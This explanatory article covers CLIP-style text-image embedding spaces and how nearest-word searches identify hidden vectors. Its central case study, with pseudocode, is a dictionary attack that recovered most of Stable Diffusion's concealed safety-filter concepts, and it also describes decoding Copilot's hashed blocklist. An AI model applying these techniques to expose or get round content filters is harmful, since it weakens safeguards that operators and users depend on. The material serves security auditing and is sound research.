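# Identifying hidden vectors in text-image models from their nearest words

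## Text-image embedding spaces and the kinds of hidden vector

A text-image embedding model turns pictures and text into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers each, in a shared embedding space. In that space, a photograph of a cat is closer to the words "a photo of a cat" than to a sentence about tax law. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Developers use such models to search image collections with written queries and to sort pictures into categories. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text half to turn a user's prompt into numbers that guide image generation.

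Some vectors in and around text-image models are hidden, meaning that nobody has stated what they represent and outsiders have to infer it. A company may publish a vector but withhold the phrase it was made from, or training may produce a vector that never had a phrase. People usually try to infer the meaning by embedding a long list of candidate words and finding those closest to the hidden vector, called its neighbours. How far these neighbours can be trusted depends on how training shaped the embedding space.

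### How CLIP-style training works

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder takes a picture and outputs a vector; the text encoder, a transformer, takes a piece of text and outputs a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes training the two together on 400 million image-text pairs.

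Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, writes out a single training step. The step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs. Each encoder's output passes through a matrix that maps it into the shared space, and the program then divides the result by its own length, so that every vector has length 1. Call the vector of image k x<sub>k</sub> and the vector of its caption y<sub>k</sub>. Multiplying every image vector with every caption vector gives an N-by-N grid of similarity scores, with the N true pairs on the diagonal and all the mismatches elsewhere. For each image, the model has to pick out the right caption from the N on offer. The loss for that task is

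image-to-text loss = −(1/N) Σ<sub>k</sub> log [ exp(x<sub>k</sub>·y<sub>k</sub> / τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(x<sub>k</sub>·y<sub>j</sub> / τ) ]

The image-to-text loss compares the score of the true caption with the scores of all the captions in the batch, and it is larger when the true caption's score is low relative to the others. The text-to-image loss has the same form, with each caption choosing among the N images, and the full loss is the average of the two. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the loss, and the model learns it along with its other parameters.

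Suppose an image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other caption in the batch. The model gives the true caption a probability of 0.525 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.01. A score of 0.30 can therefore satisfy the objective almost completely if the competing captions score lower, and the formula does not require matching pairs to score 1.

The formula also has no term that compares one caption with another. Two words end up close together because training moved both towards similar pictures, so the closeness between texts that most neighbour searches rely on is a by-product.

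Later models kept the design but changed the loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the choice among N captions with a separate yes-or-no decision on whether each image and text belong together. Its model, SigLIP, computes t(x·y) + b for each image-text combination, where t and b are learned numbers, and converts the result into a probability. The answer changes from no to yes where x·y equals −b/t, so a SigLIP score has a fixed reference point that a CLIP score lacks. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), which extends a SigLIP-type encoder to video and audio, describes contrastive training of two encoders as the dominant approach to general-purpose visual representations.

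### Cosine similarity

The scores in that grid are cosine similarities. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a·b is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1 the denominator drops out.

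For example, the hidden vector h = (2, 1, 2) has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Four candidates compare with it as follows.

| Candidate | Dot product with h | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 2, 4) | 18 | 6 | 18 / (3 × 6) = 1.00 |
| B = (1, 2, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| C = (10, 0, 0) | 20 | 10 | 20 / (3 × 10) = 0.67 |
| D = (2, −2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 0 / (3 × 3) = 0.00 |

The dot product would rank C first only because C is long. Cosine similarity ranks A first. A is h at twice the length, so the two are identical once the program scales both to length 1, which makes A an exact match. If A were not on the list, B would be the near match, the best available candidate, at an angle of about 27 degrees from h. Real spaces work the same way, but their vectors have more entries, such as 768 in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP.

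### Text vectors and token vectors

People loosely call two kinds of vector in a text encoder "the embedding of a word", and the methods in later sections search one or the other.

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The model lower-cases the text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives each token a number from a vocabulary of 49,152, adds a start marker and an end marker, and caps the sequence at 77 tokens. Each token's number selects one row from a table, and this row, a vector of 512 numbers, is the token vector. The token vectors then go through a transformer, in which each position takes in information from the positions before it. The model keeps only the output at the end marker, normalises it and maps it into the shared space. The result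 is the text vector, which represents the whole phrase.

A token vector is the same wherever its token occurs, so "bank" has the same row in a text about a river as in one about a loan. The text vector depends on every token and on their order. An outsider can check all 49,152 rows of the table, but nobody can list all the texts that fit into 77 tokens.

Token vectors and text vectors are not interchangeable. In OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP, token vectors have 512 entries and text vectors have 1,024, so their cosine similarity cannot be computed. In the ViT-B/32 version both have 512 entries, so it can be computed, but training never compared the two kinds of vector and the number has no clear meaning. Large language models also have input tables, and a row of the table likewise differs from the vector the network later computes from it.

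### Four kinds of hidden vector

The simplest kind of hidden vector is the stored encoding of an undisclosed phrase. Stable Diffusion's safety filter uses 20 of these. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) analysed the filter from its public code. The filter encodes each generated image with CLIP's image encoder and computes its cosine similarity to 17 of the vectors, each with its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the filter blacks out the image. The other three vectors make the filter stricter when an image lies close to one of them. The developers published all 20 vectors but not the phrases, saying they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit words. The low thresholds are consistent with the training objective described above and with the modality gap, an offset between the regions of the space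 that hold image vectors and text vectors.

A learned direction is a vector that comes from training or analysis, not from encoding a text. Many come from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a fire truck, whose vector breaks down into directions for things like "ladder" and "red paint". People or programs name the directions afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (2024), for instance, labels each direction with the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

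Directions matter because a network's individual units do not represent everything it has learned. OpenAI reported in 2021 that one unit in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP could often recognise photographs taken there. They suspected that the network stores the city as a direction across many units, or in some more complicated form.

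Visual tokens arise when developers connect an image encoder to a language model. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out the usual construction. The image encoder produces one vector v<sub>i</sub> for each patch of the picture; at 336 by 336 pixels with patches 14 pixels wide, that makes 576 patches. A small network, the projector, turns each v<sub>i</sub> into a vector p<sub>i</sub> of the length the language model expects, and the model receives the sequence

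[p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>m</sub>, e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>n</sub>]

where the e's are ordinary token vectors for the accompanying text. In their main experiments only the projector learns, and it learns from how well the language model predicts captions. As *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out, text input can only ever consist of rows from the table, while a visual token can land anywhere in the space. The outsider here often has the picture and knows what the patch shows. What remains hidden is how much of it the vector carries, and the answer may be nothing: Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that only about 60% of visual tokens carry meaning specific to the image.

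The last kind is the learned prompt. To make CLIP sort pictures into categories, a user normally writes a template such as "a photo of a", followed by the category name. Zhou and colleagues replaced the template's words with 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, started them at random values, and adjusted them on a few labelled images per category while keeping the rest of CLIP fixed. The learned vectors take the place of token vectors but need not match any row of the token table. The text encoder's output for the whole prompt is a second hidden vector. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) give the example of an output that starts as (0.30, 0.20, …) for a known template and becomes (0.29, 0.21, …) after learning. The coordinates do not show which concepts changed, and there may be no readable sentence that corresponds to the new vector.

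| Kind | Where it lies | Natural candidates for comparison | Original text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored encoding | Shared space | Text vectors | Yes |
| Learned direction | Often the shared space | Text vectors | No |
| Visual token | Input of a language model | Token vectors, or vectors from inside the language model | No |
| Learned prompt | Input of the text encoder; its output lies in the shared space | Token vectors for the input, text vectors for the output | No |

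When the hidden vector is a stored encoding, the correct answer is the phrase that somebody typed. The other kinds of vector have no original phrase, so a word can only describe them well or badly.

### Three senses of "reveal"

Revealing a hidden vector can mean recovering the exact text that produced it. A proposed phrase is easy to check by running it through the same encoder and comparing the two vectors. Even a perfect match doesn't reveal the original capitalization, because CLIP lower-cases its input, so "Turkey" and "turkey" produce identical vectors.

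A weaker result is to recover only the general meaning. If the stored phrase is "sailing boat" and the nearest candidate is "yacht", the outsider has identified the subject but not the exact words, which may be enough for someone who wants to know what a filter looks for. For learned directions and visual tokens, a nearest word can give at most the general meaning, and no re-encoding test can confirm it.

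The third sense is predicting what the vector does in the model, and knowing the exact text is not always enough for this. Rando and colleagues knew that one of the filter's 17 phrases was "nsfw". When they asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless attempts, because CLIP places pictures of Trump close to that phrase. With "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman" in the same sentence, the filter blocked none.

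Language models show the same split between what triggers a feature and what the feature causes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature often miss its effect on the output, and that combining evidence from inputs and outputs works best. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes a more radical hypothesis about learned prompts, that for any text there is a learned prompt whose nearest words are that text but which performs an unrelated task almost as well as the best prompt could.

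### What an outsider may hold

The vector alone is nearly useless, though how many numbers it contains helps identify the model that produced it. Three of the nine CLIP models that OpenAI released produce vectors of 768 numbers, so a vector of that size from an OpenAI CLIP model came from one of those three.

An outsider who has the encoder can turn candidate words into vectors and compare them with the hidden vector. The encoder must be the one that produced the hidden vector, because separately trained models arrange their spaces differently and a cosine similarity between vectors from two of them means little. CLIP is not always a safe guess. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, at the top of its list of image encoders, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 25th when paired with the same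 language model as the winner.

The surrounding code shows what the model compares the vector with, which threshold it uses, and what happens after the comparison. Predicting the vector's effect requires this information and usually running the model as well.

The outsider chooses only the candidate list, which limits the possible answers. Kamiya and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in a large set of image captions, including misspellings. Krojer and colleagues used 2.99 million whole captions. A search over single words can never return a two-word phrase as an exact match, however good the encoder is.

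## Matching a hidden vector against a list of words

An outsider who suspects that a hidden vector encodes an ordinary phrase can guess phrases and check each one. This resembles a dictionary attack on a stolen password file. The attacker runs a long list of likely passwords through the computation that the website uses and looks for a result that equals a stolen one. Against a text encoder, the attack needs a candidate list, a copy of the encoder and very little computing power.

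### The procedure

The outsider first needs the text encoder that produced the hidden vector. A search with the wrong encoder still returns neighbours, but they are meaningless. The outsider also needs to know where in the encoder the developers took the vector. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the text vector has 768 numbers both before and after the final matrix that maps it into the shared space, so its length does not show which version the outsider has.

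Next, the outsider lists candidate words and phrases and encodes each one in the form the developers most likely used. Adding a template such as "a photo of a" changes the vector, so a search with the template will miss a phrase that the developers encoded on its own.

The program then computes the cosine similarity between each candidate and the hidden vector. If a candidate reaches 1, up to rounding, the search for that vector is over. If none does, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring candidates for a person to look at. For several hidden vectors at once, the whole procedure is:

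```
load the text encoder that produced the hidden vectors
H = hidden vectors, scaled to length 1            (20 rows of 768 numbers)
top = an empty list for each hidden vector

for each batch of candidate texts:
    T = encode(batch), scaled to length 1         (one row per candidate)
    S = T × transpose(H)                          (all the cosines)
    for each candidate t and unsolved vector i:
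        if S[t, i] > 0.9999:
            report t as the exact match for i; mark i as solved
        else:
            add t to top[i]; keep only the ten highest scores

for each unsolved vector i:
    print top[i]
```

The threshold of 0.9999 allows for rounding, since computers store these numbers with limited precision.

Almost all the computation goes into running the encoder once per candidate. Comparing 10,000 encoded words with 20 hidden vectors takes 10,000 × 20 × 768 multiplications, about 154 million, which a graphics processor (GPU) finishes in a fraction of a second. Searching for 20 vectors therefore takes hardly more computation than searching for one. The encoded list takes up about 31 megabytes at four bytes per number, and the outsider can reuse it for any other vector from the same encoder.

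Including phrases makes the list grow quickly. A list of 10,000 words gives 100 million ordered pairs and a trillion triples. At 10,000 texts a minute, a single GPU would need about a week for the pairs and about 190 years for the triples, so an outsider usually starts with single words.

### The Stable Diffusion case

The method began with Rando and colleagues' audit of Stable Diffusion's image filter. The filter has 20 unlabelled vectors, each 768 numbers long, and 17 of them stand for blocked concepts. The other three stand for "special care" concepts, the code's term. If an image matches one of these three, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 by 0.01.

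The filter had no documentation, and its developers had not stated which encoder they used. The researchers learned that it was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from proposed but unmerged changes to Diffusers, the Hugging Face software library that includes the filter. Without that clue, they could still have identified the encoder by running their list through each of OpenAI's three CLIP models with 768-number vectors, because only the right model would give cosines of 1 for matching phrases.

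The researchers guessed that the hidden texts were short English phrases, so they built a candidate list from the 10,000 most common English words, two lists of offensive words, a list of body parts, and the names of all Reddit forums with more than 50,000 users. They chose the topical lists because a filter against explicit images probably looks for explicit words. Encoding the candidates and computing the cosines took about a minute on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GPU that anyone could rent for less than a dollar.

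The search recovered 15 of the 17 blocked concepts and 2 of the 3 special care concepts exactly. These included "uncensored", "18+" and "explicit content", the last of which the researchers worked out from the high scores of its component words. Their best guesses for the other three vectors had cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.95.

After the paper appeared, the researchers learned that a plain list of the concepts already existed in a repository of LAION, the organisation behind the image-text datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. The list confirmed their results and supplied the three missing phrases. However, it contained five special care concepts while the filter used only three, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

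The list was public but hard to find. The introduction to the repository, *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022), describes a separate classifier that takes a CLIP vector and estimates how likely the image is to be unsafe for work, but it does not mention the list. When users asked on GitHub what the hidden concepts were, the developers of Stable Diffusion did not point them to the repository.

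### What an exact match proves

An encoder in normal use involves no randomness, so the same text always gives the same vector. Different texts can also share a vector, as "Turkey" and "turkey" do in CLIP, so a match does not strictly prove that the text is the same. But a cosine of 1 means that all 768 numbers agree, up to one common scale factor, and two phrases with different words would do that only by accident. A match is therefore close to proof, however the outsider came up with the guess. Anyone can encode "uncensored" and compare the result with the stored vector, so the 17 exact matches were already well supported before the LAION list was found.

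A cosine of 0.95 sounds almost as good, but it leaves a large gap. For two vectors a and b of length 1, the distance between their end points is

‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9999 are 0.014 apart. At a cosine of 0.95, they are 0.32 apart and the angle between them is about 18 degrees. Many phrases can lie that close to a hidden vector. An outsider who finds such a match learns that the hidden phrase probably resembles the candidate, but cannot tell which of the similar phrases it is. None of the three best guesses for the Stable Diffusion filter was the phrase that the developers had encoded.

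The exact matches were easy to find because the developers had chosen from a small set. Rando and colleagues explain this using entropy, a measure of how many possibilities a guesser has to cover. A word drawn at random from a list of 10,000 is as hard to guess as a random four-digit PIN. The filter's purpose narrowed the developers' choice further.

The developers could not easily have picked phrases that were harder to guess. The filter compares text vectors with image vectors, and CLIP learned to connect the two from captions, so a phrase is useful in the filter only if it resembles what people write about explicit images. A long string of random letters would have been impossible to guess but useless for recognising those images.

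They could have blurred the vectors by adding a small random vector to each one, so that no candidate reached a cosine of 1. But a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at a right angle to any given vector, so the blurring would have shrunk all the cosines by about the same factor. The correct word would probably still have ranked first, but the outsider could not have proved that it was correct.

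### Comparison with a cryptographic hash

Rando and colleagues call the stored vectors a form of "hash" of the original phrases, but note that CLIP is certainly not a cryptographic hash function. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a fixed number of bits, often 256, and nobody can feasibly recover an arbitrary text from those bits. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords.

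A good cryptographic hash also hides similarity between inputs. Changing one letter of the input flips about half of the output bits, so the hashes of "explicit content" and "explicit contents" are no more alike than those of two unrelated phrases. An attacker learns only that a wrong guess is wrong. CLIP, by contrast, tends to give related texts similar vectors. If the right phrase is missing from the candidate list, the search still returns some related phrases, which a person can use to make new guesses.

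Hashing would not have protected the single words on the researchers' lists, however, because someone who tries every entry on a list will find a listed word whether it is stored as a hash or a vector. Websites make this harder by adding a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that attackers cannot use one table of hashes for every user. They also use deliberately slow hash functions. CLIP's text encoder is fast and uses no salt, so an attacker can encode a list once and compare it with every vector the encoder has produced.

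The filter could not have used cryptographic hashes, because it has to measure how close a generated image is to each concept, and hashing does not preserve that closeness.

A program that only needs to check whether a word is on a list can store the list as hashes. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot stored a list of 1,170 blocked words this way. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt discovered the list, which included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms.

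Copilot's hash was much weaker than a cryptographic one. The GitHub user moyix published code for decoding it. The code computes a hash by starting with a fixed number and, for each letter, multiplying the running total by 33 and combining the result with the letter's character code, keeping 32 bits each time. It decodes a hash by trying every string of eleven letters, of which there are 26<sup>11</sup>, about 3.7 quadrillion. A commenter reported in September 2021 that a more efficient search could cover eleven letters in about a minute on an ordinary processor.

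A match in this search is much weaker evidence than a cosine of 1. A 32-bit hash has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so each one corresponds to about 850,000 different eleven-letter strings on average, and someone has to look through the matches for the real word. A CLIP vector contains more information about its neighbourhood and also identifies its own phrase almost uniquely.

### The argument over publishing the words

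Stable Diffusion's developers withheld the phrases to limit users' exposure to explicit words and to protect the filter. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face contributor natolambert wrote a passage for the model card, the document that describes a published model, saying that the developers had hidden the concepts to make it less likely that anyone would reverse-engineer the filter.

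That protection lasted at most about seven weeks. Stability AI publicly released the model on 22 August 2022, and the researchers had published their decoded list by 11 October.

Rando and colleagues agreed that the concern about explicit words was valid but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it. They appealed to the computer security principle that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Open documentation also lets others find gaps and fix them.

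The decoded list showed one such gap, since all 17 blocked concepts concerned sexual content or nudity and none concerned violence or gore. A company that built a product on Stable Diffusion could not have learned this from the documentation and might have assumed the filter also covered violence. The researchers also worried that someone could use hidden concepts for censorship. Copilot's similarly hidden list contained political words, although Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment.

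In the discussion of natolambert's change, one reader also asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, because some people want to be sure the model will not generate certain things and others want to know whether the filter hides too much. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, described getting a black square in place of a picture of dolphins. The filter's code records which concepts an image matched, but only as numbers, so users can't tell from them what went wrong.

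Anyone running the software could already test whether the filter blocked any given image, so knowing the words gave little extra help in evading it. This weakens the case for keeping them secret.

### The filter and similar vectors since 2022

The phrases have been public for four years, but in June 2026 the filter's own documentation still did not list the concepts. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, published by CompVis, the research group that distributes the filter, did list CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model, so an outsider can now look up the encoder that the researchers had to find in unmerged code. Most of the card's entries were just "More information needed".

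Others have filled the gap unevenly. *Stable Diffusion Safety Checker*, a software package by woctezuma (2023), runs the filter on a folder of images and refers users to LAION's page for the meaning of each numbered concept. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) wrote in *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image safety classifiers, that the filter defines 20 sensitive concepts, and gave examples. The total is right, but it combines the 17 vectors that block an image with the 3 that only adjust the thresholds.

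Some other sources still don't name the concepts. Two years after the audit, *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a text-based alternative, described the 17 concepts as available only as vectors, without a clear identification. The code for Bumblebee's *safety checker*, which brings the filter to the programming language Elixir, has places for the 17 and 3 vectors. According to its comments, the vectors come from CLIP's text model and represent sensitive or unsafe concepts, but the comments don't list those concepts.

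The filter remains in use, although researchers now have better tools. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* still listed a safety checker as a default component of a Stable Diffusion pipeline. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers on 400 randomly chosen AI-generated images that two people had labelled safe or unsafe. The Stable Diffusion filter agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and the Moderation API, a general content-checking service, on 89.2%.

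The decoded phrases probably explain part of that result. The prompts behind the images covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content, and the filter has no phrases for the last four. The test did not break down the filter's results by category, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from missing concepts and how much from poor detection of the concepts the filter has.

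Many other safety classifiers also rely on CLIP but do not store encoded phrases. Qu and colleagues examined five conventional classifiers, four of which start from CLIP's image vectors. Of these, only the Stable Diffusion filter compares the image with the encodings of fixed phrases. Two others use a linear probe, a set of weights fitted to labelled images. The fourth, Q16, compares each image with two vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative images, both trained to separate the two groups. Like other learned vectors, these have no original phrase, so a word list can return only near matches for them.

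## How well closeness in the space tracks closeness in meaning

An outsider whose word list contains the exact phrase behind a hidden vector can identify it even if related words do not lie close together. Near matches are useful only if closeness in the space reflects closeness in meaning. Rando and colleagues relied on this when they worked out "explicit content" from its component words, reasoning that CLIP "preserves semantic similarity to some degree". Other researchers have measured that degree and found that it varies a great deal with the kind of word and with what counts as similar meaning.

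### Correlating cosines with human ratings

The usual test starts from a list of word pairs that people have rated. For a list called RG-65, 51 participants in a 1965 study scored 65 pairs of nouns from 0 to 4 for similarity of meaning. A researcher encodes both words of each pair, computes their cosine similarity and checks whether the model ranks the pairs in the same order as the people did. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

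ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's rank among the human ratings and its rank among the cosines. (The formula assumes no ties.) A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With four pairs and invented cosines, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | Human rank | Cosine | Cosine rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
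| car, automobile | 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| coffee, tea | 2 | 0.70 | 3 | 1 |
| coffee, cup | 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 4 |
| coffee, rocket | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The unrelated pair's cosine of 0.60 doesn't lower the score, because ρ depends only on the order of the pairs. The pair "coffee" and "cup" does lower it, because the two words often occur together but don't have similar meanings.

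In *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) ran this test on CLIP's text encoder and on GPT-2, a language model that has nearly the same architecture but was trained only to predict the next word. They fed each word to the models on its own. Besides RG-65, they used WordSim-353, which rates how related two words are; SimLex-999, which rates how similar they are; and SimVerb-3500, a list of verb pairs.

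| Test | CLIP, end marker, top layer | CLIP, the word itself, best layer | GPT-2, end marker, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

The 0.88 was a record for methods that learn from text collections, but it comes from the eighth of CLIP's 12 layers. An outsider with a stored encoding has something closer to the end-marker vector, which CLIP then maps into the shared space. That vector scores 0.73 on RG-65, and with only 65 pairs, the uncertainty range is about 0.6 to 0.8.

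GPT-2's end-marker scores are low partly because its vectors nearly all point the same way. The average cosine between its sentence vectors is at least 0.97 in every layer, compared with 0.25 in CLIP's top layer. GPT-2 does better at other layers and positions, with best scores of 0.44 on RG-65, 0.44 on WordSim-353, 0.25 on SimLex-999 and 0.21 on SimVerb-3500. Compared with these best scores, CLIP's end-marker vector scores clearly higher on RG-65, the same on WordSim-353 and lower on SimVerb-3500, which tests verbs.

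Wolfe and Caliskan could not tell whether CLIP's advantage over GPT-2 came from the pictures or from contrastive training, which pushes mismatched items apart. In *Robin, a Type of Cat*, Chen (2025) compared five CLIP-like text encoders with seven text-only models that were also trained contrastively, using tests of whether one word names a type of another, as "robin" does of "bird". The text-only models generally did better, so much of CLIP's lead may have little to do with pictures.

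Results for whole sentences fit this. On a standard set of 1,379 sentence pairs, Wolfe and Caliskan measured a ρ of 0.73 for CLIP and at most 0.45 for GPT-2. *Conjuring Semantic Similarity* (2024) reports that ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that the Stable Diffusion filter uses, averaged 67.0 across seven sentence-similarity tests, where 100 means perfect agreement with people. SimCSE-BERT, a text-only model with contrastive training, averaged 76.3.

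### Comparing neighbours across spaces

A correlation covers all the pairs on a list, including many that are obviously unrelated. A search for a hidden vector uses only the few nearest words, so it also matters whether the words closest together in the space are sensible neighbours.

Amatuni, He and Bergelson (2018), in *Preserved Structure Across Vector Space Representations*, show how to compare neighbours without human ratings. They took 27 things that infants often see and hear about, such as a dog, an apple and a spoon. Each had a word vector from GloVe, which learns from words that occur together in text, and an image vector from a separately trained object-recognition network. They counted one item as a neighbour of another if the distance between them was more than one standard deviation below the second item's average distance to the other 26. They then divided the number of neighbours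 shared by both spaces by the total number of neighbours.

The average overlap was 0.165, against 0.048 for random vectors, and distances in the two spaces had a correlation of 0.30 over the 351 pairs. For "car", the neighbours in both spaces included "truck" or "train", and the overlap was 0.5. For "cat" and "dog", it was zero. The word and picture spaces therefore share neighbours much more often than expected by chance, but most neighbours in one space are not neighbours in the other.

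CLIP's image and text encoders are trained together to match each caption to its own picture, but this does not force two captions to be as similar as their pictures are. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) measures the difference by comparing the cosine between two images with the cosine between their captions. As a baseline, two similar text-only models typically differed by 0.05 in the cosines they gave the same pairs of texts. The difference between CLIP's two encoders was 2.9 times as large, or about 0.145. An unrelated image model and text model differed by 3.3 times the baseline, only slightly more than CLIP's encoders.

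A filter compares the hidden vector with images, while the word search compares it with texts. A word can be close to the hidden vector even if pictures of its subject are not especially close, which limits what an outsider can conclude about the filter from the nearest words.

CLIP's image encoder also agrees fairly well with people's judgments of how similar pictures are. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) compares models' and people's similarity ratings for rock photographs from 30 categories (435 category pairs). Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o matched the human ratings best, followed by CLIP's image encoders and then networks trained only to classify images. Agreement on individual photographs was modest for all of them, probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings.

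Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, found a similar link between pictures and language. They had 302 people describe tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. The more similar two figures were according to a version of CLIP, the more similar a person's descriptions of them were, and this increase was steeper among the most similar figures. Small differences in similarity may therefore be more informative among the most similar items than among less similar ones, though this version of CLIP had been tuned on tangrams.

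### Similar things and things that go together

Words can be close in the space because they have similar meanings, like "coffee" and "tea", or because they are associated, like "coffee" and "cup". An outsider who finds that "cup" is the word nearest to a hidden vector may therefore be looking at the encoding of a drink.

CLIP's text vector scores 0.45 on WordSim-353, which rewards association, and 0.34 on SimLex-999, which penalises it. Older word vectors have the same tendency. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that FastText vectors, which are learned from neighbouring words in text, reached 0.753 on the relatedness test MTurk-771. The best baseline on SimLex-999, BERT, reached only 0.581. Vectors taken from a large language model given 48 examples scored 0.705 on SimLex-999 and 0.668 on MTurk-771. Closeness in a vector space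 can therefore reflect similarity more than association, although it does not in CLIP's text space.

The words "coffee" and "cup" are probably close together because the training objective places words near each other when they occur in captions of similar pictures, and a photograph of coffee usually shows a cup.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, measured something close to this by drawing words onto pictures and passing them through image encoders. They placed each word on 96 backgrounds, subtracted the vector of a matching picture with scrambled lettering, and averaged the results. They then found each word's ten nearest neighbours among 1,560 others. In a small version of CLIP, the capital was among a country's ten nearest words for 33 of 60 countries, but a synonym was among a word's ten nearest for only 30 of 150 words.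 For SigLIP 2, the counts were 11 of 60 capitals and 9 of 150 synonyms. Berlin is associated with Germany but not similar to it in meaning, so CLIP's nearest words included this kind of association much more often than they included synonyms.

Nouns from the same category are not reliably close together either. Gjølbye and colleagues used 384 nouns from six categories, such as animals, food and plants. About 30% of a noun's ten nearest neighbours in CLIP belonged to its own category, compared with 18% in an untrained network.

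An example with dogs shows how this can mislead a search. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, a method for removing concepts from image generators, list distances between phrases in CLIP's space:

| Compared with "dog" | Distance |
|---|---|
| cat | 0.419 |
| pig | 0.466 |
| service dog | 0.533 |
| guide dog | 0.539 |

"Cat" and "pig" are both closer to "dog" than "guide dog" is. If the vectors have length 1, their distances from "dog" correspond to cosines between 0.85 and 0.91. Someone trying to identify the vector for "dog" from a list that lacked that word would find "cat" ahead of "guide dog", and might conclude that the vector represented pets in general.

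Chen concluded that CLIP-like encoders have an inherent advantage over text-only models in telling pairs like "robin" and "bird", where one is a type of the other, from pairs like "robin" and "dove", which are types of the same thing. Chen's test compared the vector for a word with the vector for a longer phrase. Adding "a type of bird" to "robin" should barely change the vector, because a robin is a bird, while adding "a type of cat" should move it away. On HyperLex, a list of word pairs that people rated for how far one thing is a type of the other, *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.44 for an unmodified CLIP model and 0.69 for LEAR, a method designed for the task. CLIP's vectors partly capture information about types, but ranking words by cosine alone does not use it well.

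### The public-figure example

The Stable Diffusion filter shows the effect of association in practice. Rando and colleagues generated 15 harmless images of Donald Trump in a swimsuit at a pool, changing only the random seed, a number that makes each image different. The filter blocked 8 of them, but it blocked none when the researchers put other people into the same prompt. All the blocked images they show exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+".

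The swimsuit and the pool appeared in every version of the sentence, so they cannot explain the difference on their own. The researchers attributed it to an association between Trump and "nsfw" in CLIP's space, and warned that such unexpected associations can make a filter unfair to particular people.

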